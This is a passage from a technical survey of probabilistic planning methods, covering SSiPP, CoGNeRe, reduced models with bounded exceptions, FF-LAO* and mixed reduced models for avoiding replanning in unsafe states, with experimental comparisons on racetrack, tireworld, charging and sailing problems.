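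RFF's first author, Teichteil-Königsbuch, later addressed dead ends directly in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*. The paper proposes first maximizing the probability of reaching the goal, then minimizing the average cost of the successful trips.

### Precautionary planning

Precautionary planning, a method by Foss, Onder and Smith, starts with a deterministic plan, looks for outcomes that replanning could not repair, and deals with those first. It replans for recoverable outcomes only if they occur.

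Suppose a truck has to cross a desert. It has a 10% chance of taking a wrong turn, which would delay it by an hour, and a 1% chance of losing its coolant, which would strand it unless it carries water. With a 5% threshold, RFF would plan a route back from the wrong turn and then stop planning, because the remaining 1% risk is below the threshold. A precautionary planner would load water before setting out and replan only if the truck took the wrong turn.

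A prepared response cannot help a truck that is already stranded, so the planner must change an earlier part of the plan beforehand, even if that part would have gone well. RFF does not make this kind of change.

Unrecoverable outcomes are hard to recognize. The all-outcomes test for dead ends misses any state from which the agent still has a slim chance of reaching the goal, so a precautionary planner that relied on this test would not plan for such a state in advance. It would replan only after reaching the state, as it would after a wrong turn.

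### Short-sighted planning

A planner can keep all unlikely outcomes for a limited distance instead of dropping them, as SSiPP did in the tireworld tests, where probability set the boundary of each short-sighted problem. In another version, Trevizan and Veloso set the boundary by a number of actions, t. The problem then contains every state that the agent could reach from its current state in at most t actions. The states that it could reach in t actions but no fewer become temporary goals, and a heuristic estimates the remaining cost from each.

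With SSiPP, the agent can always carry out at least t actions before it has to replan, unless it reaches the real goal sooner. After that, replanning may be certain. RFF instead limits the probability of replanning, but the agent may have to replan after the first action. Trevizan and Veloso list combining the two guarantees as future work.

Limiting distance also differs from limiting the number of actions. Suppose an action costs 1, reaches the goal with probability 0.25 and otherwise changes nothing. A planner that looks two actions ahead and estimates zero cost beyond that gets an expected cost of 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75. In the short-sighted problem with t = 2, the goal is one action away and the agent can try as often as it likes, so the planner gets the correct expected cost of 4. Trevizan and Veloso prove that if the heuristic never overestimates, the short-sighted value is at least as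 accurate as the look-ahead value and never exceeds the true one.

SSiPP also learns from each short-sighted problem it solves, storing the resulting values and using them as estimates in later problems. If the agent loops, the stored values of the states in the loop keep rising until another route has a lower estimate. After enough runs, the stored values converge to the true values for every state that matters to the optimal policy.

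This guarantee assumes that a goal is reachable from every state, so it does not cover problems with dead ends unless the designer adds something like a give-up action. Learning can take place in simulation, but an agent that starts acting before the values have converged may still make a poor choice.

A small t makes each subproblem easy to solve but can hide a dead end. Suppose an agent can't turn round once it enters a valley, and a gate at the far end, ten actions away, may turn out to be permanently locked. With t = 3 and a heuristic of zero, SSiPP can't detect this risk until the agent is already in the valley. The tireworld is easier in this respect because a flat tire strands the car immediately. The tuned version of SSiPP used t = 8 there and beat all the other planners on the seven largest of the fifteen problems.

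Trevizan and Veloso used racetrack problems to measure how the lookahead t affected the time SSiPP took to find the optimal cost. A car's attempts to accelerate failed one time in ten, and repairing it after a crash cost as much as 50 ordinary moves. At first, increasing t reduced the total time steeply because the planner needed fewer rounds of learning. Increases beyond t = 32 on five of the tracks, and t = 128 on the sixth, made no difference. Covering the whole optimal policy in a single problem would have required a t between 71 and 869.

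### CoGNeRe

Schmalz, supervised by Trevizan, developed CoGNeRe to combine the speed of classical planning with a guarantee of optimality. Like FF-Replan, it plans in the all-outcomes model, where the planner can choose the outcome of each action, but it can use a plan that relies on favourable outcomes only in combination with plans for the unfavourable outcomes the same actions can have.

The climber problem shows how this works. In the all-outcomes model, "climb down alone and survive" is a plan with a cost of 1. "Climb down alone, fall and give up" is another, with a cost of 1 + D, where D is the penalty for giving up. CoGNeRe treats a policy as a mixture of such plans and requires the proportions to match the real probabilities. If it uses the unaided climb at all, it has to use 60% of the first plan and 40% of the second:

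0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 + D) = 1 + 0.4D

The full model gives the same cost. With the penalty of 500 used in Schmalz's experiments, climbing alone costs 201 and calling for help costs 2.

A problem of any size has far too many plans to list. CoGNeRe therefore uses column generation, a technique from operations research for problems with more variables than a computer can write down:

1. Start with a few plans and find the cheapest mixture of them that respects the probabilities.
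2. From that solution, adjust the costs in the deterministic model so that a plan has a negative total cost if adding it could improve the mixture.
3. Search for such a plan. If there is one, add it and find the cheapest mixture again.
4. If there is none, the current mixture is an optimal policy.

The mixture may also include cycles, because a real agent sometimes has to repeat actions. In problems without cycles, the procedure gives an upper limit on how much the policy can still improve. If the current policy costs 20 and the best plan in the search has an adjusted cost of −3, no policy can cost less than 17. Schmalz also suggests, in a follow-up abstract, that CoGNeRe could stop as soon as its policy reaches the goal with probability above 0.9, whereas RFF's threshold is on the probability of replanning.

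The thesis compares CoGNeRe with RFF in ten runs per problem. The table shows one setting of CoGNeRe that Schmalz tried on all the problems. RFF did not find an optimal policy for any of the seven problems.

| Problem | CoGNeRe runs that found the optimal policy | Average time to find it | Time until RFF stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 5 blocks | 10 | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 10 | 17 s | 1 s |
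| Exploding Blocksworld, 5 blocks | 10 | 1.9 s | 0.2 s |
| Exploding Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 10 | 41 s | 5 s |
| Tireworld, 25 cities | 10 | 15 s | 0.25 s |
| Tireworld, 48 cities | 0 | none within 30 minutes | 10 s |
| Tireworld, 120 cities | 0 | none within 10 minutes | 0.5 s |

Most of RFF's times are no longer than the interval between measurements, so it may have been even faster. On the larger Exploding Blocksworld problem, CoGNeRe found the optimal policy in 41 seconds but needed about 18 minutes to prove it optimal, and three of the ten runs ended without a proof.

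In the 120-city tireworld, no planner in the comparison came close to the best possible chance of reaching the goal. A guarantee of eventually finding the best policy is little help to an agent that must start acting in ten minutes. SSiPP had earlier succeeded in every round on much larger tireworlds when its boundary was set by probability.

CoGNeRe spends most of its time on the deterministic searches. The adjusted costs can be negative, and if a cycle has a negative total, there is no shortest path because each extra trip around the cycle lowers the total further. Standard classical planners can't handle such problems. Because of rounding errors, Schmalz also had to change the explosion probabilities to 0.5 before the calculations would work. The follow-up abstract restricts the method for now to problems without cycles, such as deliveries with limited fuel. It also predicts that CoGNeRe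 will generally take longer than LRTDP to reach the optimal policy, and presents good intermediate policies as CoGNeRe's main advantage.

Schmalz and Trevizan have since published other solvers. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) introduced CARL, which handles problems with a limit on a secondary cost, such as saving time within a budget. The follow-up abstract had proposed CoGNeRe for such problems, but CARL solves a series of ordinary SSPs instead. Another solver, CG-iLAO*, searches the full model and saves work by evaluating fewer actions. In *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026), they report that CG-iLAO* was on average 2.8 times as fast as iLAO*, a variant of LAO*, and 3.7 times as fast as LRTDP.

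## Reduced models that plan for a bounded number of exceptions

A planner can limit how many unexpected outcomes it prepares for. For example, it might plan a response to any one mishap during a trip, or to any two, and ignore the possibility of more. Robust FF instead limits the probability that the agent leaves its plan, and SSiPP limits how far ahead the planner looks.

Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, divided the effects of each action into likely primary effects and unlikely secondary ones, and produced plans that still work if up to n faults occur. Domshlak (2013), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, presents this as a compromise between classical planning, which assumes that nothing goes wrong, and contingent planning, which prepares for everything that could. Pineda, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty*, then applied a limit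 on faults to problems with known probabilities. When they added possible errors to LAO*'s model, LAO* did much worse because the number of reachable states grew dramatically. Limiting the number of faults restrains this growth.

### Primary outcomes and exceptions

*Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014) turned this idea into a family of models with two limits, l and k. Each action has at most l primary outcomes, which the model always includes. Each occurrence of any other outcome counts as an exception, and the model allows at most k exceptions in a single course of events.

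To keep count, the model replaces each state s with a pair (s, j), where j is the number of exceptions it still allows for. The agent starts with j = k. Suppose an action has an outcome with probability p that leads to state s′. The transition rule depends on j:

- If j is above 0, the model uses the true probabilities. A primary outcome leads to (s′, j) with probability p, and any other outcome leads to (s′, j − 1) with probability p.
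- If j is 0, only primary outcomes can occur. Each leads to (s′, 0) with probability p/P, where P is the total probability of the action's primary outcomes.

Costs and goals stay the same as in the original problem.

With l = 1 and k = 0, the model keeps one outcome per action and allows no exceptions, so it is a single-outcome determinization. If the designer makes the most probable outcome primary, it is the most-likely-outcome determinization used by the planner that won the 2004 competition. If every outcome is primary, the reduced model is the full model. All-outcomes determinization is not a reduced model of this kind.

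The counter multiplies the total number of states by k + 1, but the agent can reach far fewer than that. If ten actions in a row each have one primary outcome and one other, the full model has 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. The reduced model has 1 with k = 0, 11 with k = 1, 56 with k = 2 and 176 with k = 3. This speeds up heuristic search algorithms such as LAO*, whose running time depends mainly on the number of reachable states.

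In the climber problem, k = 1 is enough. Allowing one exception lets the planner account for the fall, so it computes the correct expected cost of climbing down alone and makes the same choice as it would with the full model.

### Planning the next stretch while acting

More than k exceptions may occur during execution, so the agent needs a way to continue. Pineda and Zilberstein use a continual planner, which computes the next plan while the agent carries out the current one:

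1. Solve the reduced model from the start state with j = k.
2. Follow the plan, subtracting 1 from j after each exception.
3. When j reaches 0, take the action that the plan gives for the current state, and compute a new plan while that action is under way.
4. When the action ends, reset j to k and switch to the new plan.

The outcome of the current action is still unknown in step 3, so the new plan has to cover every possible outcome, including the exceptions. The planner therefore adds an artificial start state with a single free action that leads to each possible next state with its true probability.

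If computing the new plan takes longer than carrying out the action, the agent has to wait. A second version avoids this by planning during every action, not only when j is 0. It can stop at any moment and return the best action it has found so far.

### Calculating the true expected cost

A reduced model underestimates the cost of a plan if it leaves out high-cost outcomes, so its estimates don't reliably predict how well the agent will do. Researchers usually measure the true cost by simulation, but they can calculate it exactly for this continual planner.

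The calculation needs the planner's chosen action, a, for every pair (s, j). Once these actions are fixed, the agent's progress is a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. The true expected cost V then satisfies two equations:

V(s, j) = C(s,a) + Σ T′((s,j), a, (s′,j′)) V(s′, j′), if j is above 0

V(s, 0) = C(s,a) + Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′) V(s′, k)

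T′ is the reduced model's transition function, which uses the true probabilities when j is above 0. The second equation uses the original function T because exceptions can still occur when the reduced model no longer includes them. Its last term has k instead of 0 because the agent switches to a new plan.

The earlier action costs 1, reaches the goal with probability 0.75 and otherwise changes nothing. With success as the primary outcome, the estimated cost in the reduced model is 1 for k = 0, 1.25 for k = 1 and about 1.31 for k = 2. The agent behaves the same way whatever the value of k, trying again after each failure, so the equations above give a cost of 4/3 in all three cases.

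### What the limit leaves out

At the start of each plan, the model leaves out every course of events with more than k exceptions, even though it is often likely that one of them will occur. The table shows the probability that a trip of 20 actions has more than k exceptions, assuming that exceptions occur independently.

| k | Chance of an exception is 0.1 per action | Chance of an exception is 0.01 per action |
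|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 18% |
| 1 | 61% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 32% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 13% | 0.004% |

Exceeding the limit of k exceptions is not always harmful, because the agent then gets a new plan that again accounts for up to k exceptions. The danger is an accident that takes more than k exceptions to happen but that the agent can no longer avoid after the k-th.

Suppose a boat with one spare engine can cross a bay in 20 steps or follow the coast in 25. The engine in use fails with probability 0.01 at each step. Switching to the spare takes no time, but losing both engines in the bay carries a penalty of 1,000. The coastal route is always safe.

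With k = 1, the model allows for the first engine failure but not the second, so the crossing appears to cost 20 and the planner chooses it. But the boat would lose both engines on 1.7% of crossings, which adds about 17 to the expected cost. If the planner replans after the first failure and sends the boat to the nearer shore, the risk falls to about 0.9%. Following the coast would still have been better, and a planner with k = 2 would have chosen that route.

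The counter also treats all exceptions alike. Suppose the climber has to pack some tools before leaving the roof and may drop one. With k = 1, a dropped tool uses up the one allowed exception. The old plan allows for no further exceptions after that, so its next action is to climb down alone. The continual planner takes that action while computing a new plan, and the climber dies 40% of the time. The version that plans during every action avoids this error if it has time to finish, because it always uses the action for j = k.

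The same k applies in every state, but Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that not all states are suitable for replanning. *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy) drops this uniform rule and combines several reduced models.

### One or two outcomes on the racetrack

Pineda and Zilberstein also used the racetrack problem to test the value of extra primary outcomes. A state is the car's position and velocity in two dimensions. The driver can raise, lower or keep the speed in each dimension, which gives nine actions. The car may slip or accelerate wrongly.

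Choosing primary outcomes separately for all nine actions would have produced too many models to compare, so the researchers made one choice for the actions that change speed in both dimensions, one for those that change it in a single dimension, and one for keeping the current velocity. They calculated the true cost of every model with k = 0. The table gives the increase over the optimal cost for the best model of each kind. The all-outcomes figures come from 1,000 simulations.

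| Track | States | Best model with one outcome | Best model with up to two outcomes | All-outcomes determinization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 239 | 9% | 5% | 127% |
| Medium | 2,219 | 28% | 7% | 119% |
| Large | 24,587 | 49% | 12% | 103% |

*Efficient Probabilistic Reasoning Using Partial State-Space Exploration* (Pineda, 2019) states in its text that the increase for two outcomes is below 5%, but the accompanying table has the same figures as this one.

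The 2014 experiments followed the same pattern. On a track with 34,991 states and three alternative finish lines, Pineda and Zilberstein found increases of 14%, 29% and 20% for the best single outcome, and 1%, 7% and 4% for the best model with up to two outcomes.

These are the best results any choice of outcomes could give. Finding them required checking every choice against the full problem, which isn't feasible for a planner that needs a shortcut.

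### Adding exceptions on the racetrack

The next experiment varied k on a track with 34,897 states, again with three finish lines, G1, G2 and G3. The probability was 0.1 for slipping and 0.05 for a wrong acceleration. This time the researchers chose the primary outcomes on a smaller track instead of searching for the best ones. The costs are exact, and the planning times are averages over 500 simulations.

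| Model | Cost, G1 | Cost, G2 | Cost, G3 | Time, G1 | Time, G2 | Time, G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 16.03 | 14.96 | 20.00 | 7,610 | 8,244 | 6,813 |
| l = 1, k = 0 | 19.16 | 20.14 | 23.83 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| l = 1, k = 1 | 16.42 | 15.51 | 20.69 | 26 | 136 | 126 |
| l = 1, k = 2 | 16.19 | 15.12 | 20.30 | 495 | 1,309 | 1,723 |
| l = 1, k = 3 | 16.10 | 15.03 | 20.15 | 3,640 | 4,871 | 8,093 |
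| l = 2, k = 0 | 18.35 | 19.28 | 24.09 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| l = 2, k = 1 | 16.35 | 15.40 | 20.51 | 120 | 151 | 489 |
| l = 2, k = 2 | 16.26 | 15.15 | 20.31 | 1,978 | 1,138 | 5,306 |
| l = 2, k = 3 | 16.08 | 15.01 | 20.21 | 7,285 | 4,400 | 18,501 |

The 2019 paper gives no unit for the planning times. A similar table from 2014 is in milliseconds.

Allowing one exception made by far the largest difference. For G2, the determinization's cost was 35% above the optimum, and with k = 1 the excess fell to 4%. Planning with k = 1 still took about one-sixtieth as long as with the full model. Across the three finish lines, allowing the first exception removed 82% to 89% of the excess cost.

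Many of these trips must have had more than one exception, since even the best policy needs 15 to 20 moves. The low cost with k = 1 therefore depends on replanning. The car only has to leave itself room for the next error, because it will have a new plan before another error occurs. Larger values of k reduced the cost a little more, but planning times rose steeply. For G3 with k = 3, planning took longer than with the full model.

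The 2014 experiments also added planning time to the total cost, with one second counting as much as one action. For G3, Pineda and Zilberstein measured a total cost of 21.93 when LAO* solved the full model, 26.12 for determinization (k = 0) and 18.91 for l = 1 and k = 1. Determinization did worst even though it needed only 5 milliseconds of planning. Its total includes the cost of braking, because the car had no action ready after an exception and had to stop while the planner worked, whereas with k = 1 it could keep driving.

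Pineda and Zilberstein tested the version that plans during every action with time limits from 0.05 to 6.4 seconds per move. The model with l = 1 and k = 1 did best at every limit up to 0.2 seconds. The full model needed at least 3.2 seconds per move to do about as well as the models with k = 1. The models with k = 0 did not improve with extra time because they were so simple that the planner had already solved them.

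### When a fuller model gives a worse plan

For G3 with k = 0, adding a second primary outcome, a slip when the car accelerates in one dimension, raised the cost from 23.83 to 24.09. The model still left out slips when the car accelerates in both dimensions, although these are just as likely. This may have made accelerating in both dimensions look too attractive, but the researchers don't explain the result.

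For example, say road A takes 10 moves and road B takes 11. Each road has a 0.2 chance of an accident that adds 10 moves, so the true expected totals are 12 and 13 moves. A model that leaves out both accidents gives totals of 10 and 11, and the planner correctly chooses A. If the model includes only the accident on A, the totals become 12 and 11, and the planner chooses B, the worse road.

A higher k can also lead to a worse plan, although none of the racetrack results show this. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* mentions in a footnote that such cases are possible. Suppose road A takes 10 moves and has a 0.1 chance of a 20-move delay, so its true expected length is 12 moves. Road B takes 11 moves and ends at two bridges, each closed with probability 0.3. One closed bridge causes no delay, but if both are closed, the driver loses 100 moves. The true expected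 length of B is 11 + 0.09 × 100 = 20 moves.

| k | Estimated cost of road A | Estimated cost of road B | Choice | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | A | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 11 | B | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | A | 12 |

With k = 1, the model includes the delay on road A but not two bridge closures on road B. By the time the driver finds the first bridge closed and replans, it is too late to take road A.

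### Learning which outcomes to keep

No simple rule for choosing outcomes works in every domain, as the triangle tireworld and ztravel showed. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore choose the outcomes by testing them on a small problem, then use the same choice on larger problems from the same domain. They call it a strong assumption that what works on the small problem will also work on the larger ones.

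Their first method is greedy, meaning that it makes the best single change at each step without looking further ahead:

1. Start with every outcome as a primary outcome.
2. For each outcome, calculate the true expected cost of the continual planner if that outcome were no longer primary.
3. Remove the outcome whose removal gives the lowest cost.
4. Repeat until no action has more than l primary outcomes and the cost has risen beyond a set tolerance.

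Each calculation needs an action for every state, and for k above 0 it takes longer than solving the original problem, so the method is practical only because the training problem is small. In the racetrack experiments with different values of k, the training track had 1,367 states. For l = 1, learning only reproduced the usual rule of keeping each action's most likely outcome.

Removing outcomes can create dead ends that the original problem doesn't have. Suppose a passenger has to board and then leave a plane, as in ztravel, and each attempt usually changes nothing. If "nothing happens" is the only primary outcome of both actions, the passenger needs two exceptions to complete the trip. The goal is then reachable in the model only if k is at least 2, or at least 4 with two passengers.

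The greedy method rejects any removal that creates a dead end. To check for one, it adds an artificial state that leads to every other state, and makes every goal lead back to it. The model then has no dead ends exactly when the agent can get from any state to any other by way of a goal. The method starts with all the outcomes because a model with none would already have dead ends.

The greedy method has no standard guarantee of coming close to the best choice. Such guarantees usually require the objective to be submodular, which means that adding an item to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Pineda and Zilberstein show that their objective is not submodular, using a problem with two actions, A and B. Each action costs 1 and leads to a state with a known remaining cost.

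| Action | Bad outcome | Good outcome | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 more, probability 0.1 | 10 more, probability 0.9 | 20 |
| B | 95 more, probability 0.5 | 5 more, probability 0.5 | 51 |

In a model that contains only A's bad outcome and B's good one, A appears to cost 101 and B 6, so the planner chooses B. Adding A's good outcome lowers the estimate for A to 20, but this is still higher than B's, so the planner still chooses B and the plan does not improve.

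Now suppose the model also contains B's bad outcome. B then appears to cost 51, so adding A's good outcome makes the planner switch to A, which saves 31. The same addition therefore helps the larger model more than the smaller one. A greedy method that judges outcomes one at a time can miss a pair that is useful only together.

For models with a single primary outcome, Pineda and Zilberstein also use a brute-force method. It tries every determinization of the domain on one small problem and estimates the results by simulation. Among the determinizations with the highest success rate, it picks the one with the lowest cost. In four domains from the 2008 competition, it made these choices:

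| Domain | Outcomes kept, with their true probabilities |
|---|---|
| Triangle tireworld | Every move causes a flat tire (0.5) |
| Exploding Blocksworld | A block explodes when put on the table (0.4) but not when put on another block (0.9) |
| Blocksworld | Picking up a block fails (0.25), putting a tower on a block fails (0.9), and the other three actions succeed (0.75, 0.75 and 0.1) |
| Zenotravel | All five actions that complete an activity succeed (between 0.04 and 0.5) |

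The method chose a pessimistic model for the tireworld and an optimistic one for Zenotravel, where a failed attempt only wastes time. In Exploding Blocksworld, the model it chose leads the planner to avoid putting blocks on the table. The choice for Blocksworld follows no obvious principle but may not matter much, because all the planners in the comparison solved every Blocksworld problem.

### FF-LAO*

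Even a reduced model can be too large to solve optimally. In 2014, Pineda and Zilberstein translated models with k = 1 back into PPDDL so that existing planners could use them, adding a yes-or-no variable to record whether an exception has occurred. They later developed a faster planner, FF-LAO*, for models with one primary outcome per action.

FF-LAO* uses LAO* to search the model with its true probabilities while the counter j is above 0. Once j reaches 0, every action is deterministic, so FF can plan the rest of the way to the goal. FF-LAO* uses the cost of FF's plan as the value of the state where the plan begins, and stores a value and an action for each later state on the plan. If FF finds no plan, FF-LAO* assigns the state an infinite cost, and LAO* searches for a way to avoid it.

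During execution, the agent uses only actions that the planner computed for j = k, and replans when it has no such action for the current state. The climber who drops a tool would therefore get a new plan before doing anything dangerous, but may have to wait for it. With k = 0, FF-LAO* is essentially FF-Replan with a better choice of outcomes.

If some policy is certain to reach the goal in the reduced model, FF-LAO* will find one in finite time. This guarantee does not extend to the original problem, where the exceptions that the model leaves out can still occur. FF's plans may also be longer than necessary.

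Pineda and Zilberstein compared FF-LAO* with four other planners on the first ten problems from each of the four domains. Each planner had 20 minutes to complete 50 rounds of a problem.

| Domain | FF-LAO* | FF-Replan, single-outcome | FF-Replan, all-outcomes | Robust FF | SSiPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | all rounds | all rounds | all rounds | all rounds | all rounds |
| Triangle tireworld | all rounds | all rounds | success fell quickly on larger maps | ran out of time on the last three maps | success fell quickly on larger maps |
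| Exploding Blocksworld | 252 of 500 | 187 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 187 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Zenotravel | all rounds | almost none | all rounds | almost none | almost none |

FF-LAO* was the only planner that did well in all four domains. It used k = 0 in the tireworld and Zenotravel, so its success there came entirely from the choice of outcomes. The single-outcome variant of FF-Replan matched it in the tireworld by luck. A flat tire and no flat tire each had a probability of exactly 0.5, and the program happened to keep the outcome with the flat.

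In Exploding Blocksworld, the learned determinization worked best on the smallest problem but did not suit most of the others. With k = 0, FF-LAO* succeeded on only three of the ten problems, for at most 150 successful rounds, fewer than either variant of FF-Replan. Allowing for exceptions made up for the poor choice, with 214 successful rounds for k = 1 and 252 for k = 3.

The comparison somewhat favors FF-LAO*, because its reported result for each domain is the best from values of k from 0 to 3. SSiPP used a lookahead of three actions throughout, although it had done much better in the tireworld with other settings. The difference between 252 and 250 successes in Exploding Blocksworld is too small to matter.

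Pineda and Zilberstein couldn't obtain the code for FF-Hindsight+, so they compared FF-LAO* with its published results. FF-LAO* had 1,078 of a possible 1,200 successes on the same domains, with 20 minutes per problem. They estimate that FF-Hindsight+ had at most 1,084, with 30 minutes per problem on an older computer.

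## Mixed reduced models and replanning in unsafe states

On the racetrack, an agent that must wait for a new plan only loses time, but in other places stopping to plan is dangerous. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore propose using the full model where an ignored outcome could leave the agent without a plan somewhere it is dangerous to stop, and a simple model everywhere else.

### Replanning as a side effect

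In one example, a robot travels on a sidewalk next to a street. It slides into the street with probability 0.1 when it moves fast and 0.02 when it moves slowly. Most-likely-outcome determinization drops the slide at both speeds, so slowing down has no benefit in the planner's model.

Suppose the trip takes ten fast steps or twenty slow ones, and the probabilities apply to each step. The robot would slide at least once on 65% of fast trips and 33% of slow ones. After each slide, it would be in the street with no action to take until the planner finished. An autonomous car that misses its turn and has to replan in the middle of an intersection has the same problem.

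Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this a negative side effect of planning with a reduced model. They take the term from a 2016 AI safety paper by Amodei and colleagues and use it for undesirable effects on parts of the environment that the agent's objective doesn't cover. They class replanning in an unsafe state as irreversible, fully observable and avoidable. It is avoidable because an agent that had solved the full model would already have an action for the street.

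The formal definition needs one new function. D(s′) is true if a person has marked state s′ as unsafe for deliberation, which here means planning during execution. For a reduced model M′, the set of negative side effects is:

NSE(M′) = { s′ : T(s,a,s′) > 0, D(s′) is true, and s′ is not in θ′(s,a) }

A state belongs to the set if some action can really lead to it, someone has marked it, and the reduced model omits it from that action's outcomes. The street meets all three conditions under most-likely-outcome determinization.

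The set does not depend on the agent's policy or on how likely the outcomes are, so it includes dangers that the agent will never go near. It can also include states for which the agent has an action. For example, a robot that plans to cross at a certain point has an action for that part of the street, even if the model omits the possibility of sliding there. In their experiments, the researchers counted only the marked states that the agent reached without having an action.

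### Outcome selection principles and portfolios

An outcome selection principle is a rule, such as "keep the most likely outcome", that determines how many outcomes of an action a reduced model keeps, and which ones. Planners usually apply a single rule to the whole problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues objected to this in 2018, arguing that a robot crossing a building may manage well with a simple model in open areas but, in a narrow corridor, need one that includes more outcomes.

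Their alternative is a portfolio, a set Z of several outcome selection principles, together with a model selector Φ that assigns one of them to every pair of a state and an action:

T′(s,a,s′) = T_ρ(s,a,s′), where ρ = Φ(s,a)

T_ρ is the transition function that principle ρ produces. The combined model is still an SSP, so any SSP planner can solve it.

The simplest version is the 0/1 reduced model, in which the selector keeps either one outcome of an action or all of them. This could help in the triangle tireworld. If flats have a probability of 0.4, most-likely-outcome determinization drops them everywhere, and the car takes the short road. If a designer marks the states in which the car is stranded, a mixed model could keep flats on the short road and drop them on the long one, where every stop has a spare. The planner would then take the long road and, if a tire went flat, replan next to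 a spare.

The extra detail has to go into the states that lead to the danger. If the robot's model had every outcome for actions taken in the street but still left out the slide, the planner would not plan for being in the street. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also considered penalizing replanning in risky states, but concluded that this would help only if the planner searched all possible reduced models, which takes too long.

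If some policy is sure to reach the goal in the original problem, at least one 0/1 model trivially preserves that possibility, because the full model is itself a 0/1 model. It is harder to find a mixture that is both safe and small. Even with the single outcome already fixed for each action, a problem with 20 state-action pairs has more than a million possible mixtures. Testing the principles one pair at a time takes on the order of |A| × |S|² evaluations in the worst case, or about ten million for ten actions and 1,000 states.

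### Choosing where to use the full model

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use a faster, approximate procedure:

1. A person supplies features that identify unsafe states.
2. The planner takes random walks of limited length through the problem and builds a small sample problem from them.
3. It solves the samples with LAO* and calculates the probability of reaching a marked state.
4. It uses the full model in states where this probability meets a threshold, and a determinization in all others.

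The experiments used 30 samples and a threshold of 0.25. The planner ties its estimates to the features, so it can presumably apply them to states that no walk visited.

Whether this procedure protects the robot on the sidewalk depends on how far ahead it looks. The chance of a slide in a single step is 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. Both are below the threshold of 0.25, so a planner that looks one step ahead would ignore slides altogether. At high speed, the chance of a slide rises to 0.27 over three steps, which is above the threshold. At low speed, it takes 15 steps to pass the threshold. A designer can lower the threshold, but the planner then uses the full model in more states and takes longer.

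The threshold also doesn't depend on how severe an outcome is. A 30% chance of ending up on a muddy verge meets it if someone has marked the verge, but a 10% chance of ending up in fast traffic does not. The threshold applies to each state separately, whereas Robust FF's threshold limits the probability of replanning over the whole trip.

Random walks, like Robust FF's simulations, can also miss a rare danger. If the robot is likely to slide only at one steep driveway and 1% of walks pass it, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 sampled walks includes it. The estimates approach the true values as the walks become longer and more numerous, but the procedure also becomes slower.

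### Tests in charging, racing and sailing

The researchers compared the mixed model with most-likely-outcome determinization and with a model that keeps two outcomes of every action and includes no exceptions. They averaged the results over 100 trials of each problem in three domains.

In the first domain, an electric car can buy electricity from the grid or sell it back while its owner is at work. Every half hour, the car charges or discharges at one of three speeds, or stays idle. The owner wants a certain charge by departure, but the departure time is not known in advance. A state counts as risky if the car can no longer reach the required charge in the time left.

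The researchers selected 25 representative charging schedules from four months of records from an American university campus in 2017. They changed the parking times to allow stays of up to eight hours, because the real cars left the charger as soon as they had enough charge. They took prices from a real tariff and modeled the battery on a Nissan Leaf's.

The second domain is a harder version of the racetrack, with a 0.1 probability of slipping and a 0.2 probability of a random change in acceleration. In the third, a boat sails across a grid while the wind changes direction at random.

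The table shows a selection of the problems, including all four versions of the charging problem, which differ in their reward functions. "Unprepared" is the average number of marked states that the agent reached without an action. "Extra cost" is the increase over the optimal cost.

| Problem | Unprepared, most likely outcome | Unprepared, two outcomes | Unprepared, mixed | Extra cost, most likely outcome | Extra cost, two outcomes | Extra cost, mixed |
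|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging 1 | 12.91 | 7.16 | 0 | 28% | 48% | 7% |
| Charging 2 | 11.88 | 6.60 | 0 | 35% | 36% | 5% |
| Charging 3 | 19.42 | 8.24 | 0 | 39% | 31% | 10% |
| Charging 4 | 19.90 | 12.09 | 0 | 32% | 27% | 11% |
| Racetrack-Square-3 | 20.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 25% | 22% | 0.3% |
| Racetrack-Ring-5 | 26.20 | 11.58 | 17.00 | 58% | 30% | 17% |
| Racetrack-Ring-6 | 28.00 | 3.33 | 3.28 | 31% | 6% | 8% |
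| Sailing-40, goal in the corner | 13.51 | 15.98 | 9.88 | 63% | 20% | 3% |
| Sailing-40, goal in the middle | 9.59 | 33.15 | 1.11 | 66% | 38% | 3% |

The results are clearest for charging, where the mixed model never left the car unprepared and reduced the extra cost from 28–39% to 5–11%. The counts for the other two models are hard to interpret, because no car could reach 19.9 risky states in an eight-hour stay, which has only 16 half-hour steps. The researchers say they aggregated the results over the 25 cases. If the figures are totals, most-likely-outcome determinization left the car unprepared between 0.5 and 0.8 times per stay.

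On the racetrack, the mixed model's advantage over the two-outcome model was much smaller. Across the six tracks, unprepared states totaled 37 for the mixed model, 42 for the two-outcome model and 142 for determinization. On Ring-5, the mixed model did worse than the two-outcome model, with 17.00 against 11.58. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein don't explain this. One possible reason is that the mixed model keeps only one outcome wherever the estimated risk is below 25%, while the two-outcome model always keeps two.

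The model that left the agent unprepared least often did not always have the lowest cost. On Square-3, the two-outcome model never left the car unprepared but cost 22% more than the optimal policy, while the mixed model had a few unprepared states and almost no extra cost. In both sailing problems in the table, keeping two outcomes instead of one reduced the cost but left the boat unprepared more often.

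The mixed model also saved time compared with solving the full problem, even with replanning included:

| Domain | Time saved, most likely outcome | Time saved, two outcomes | Time saved, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 31–56% | 16–29% | 21–46% |
| Racetrack | 94–99.9% | 34–99% | 92–99.7% |
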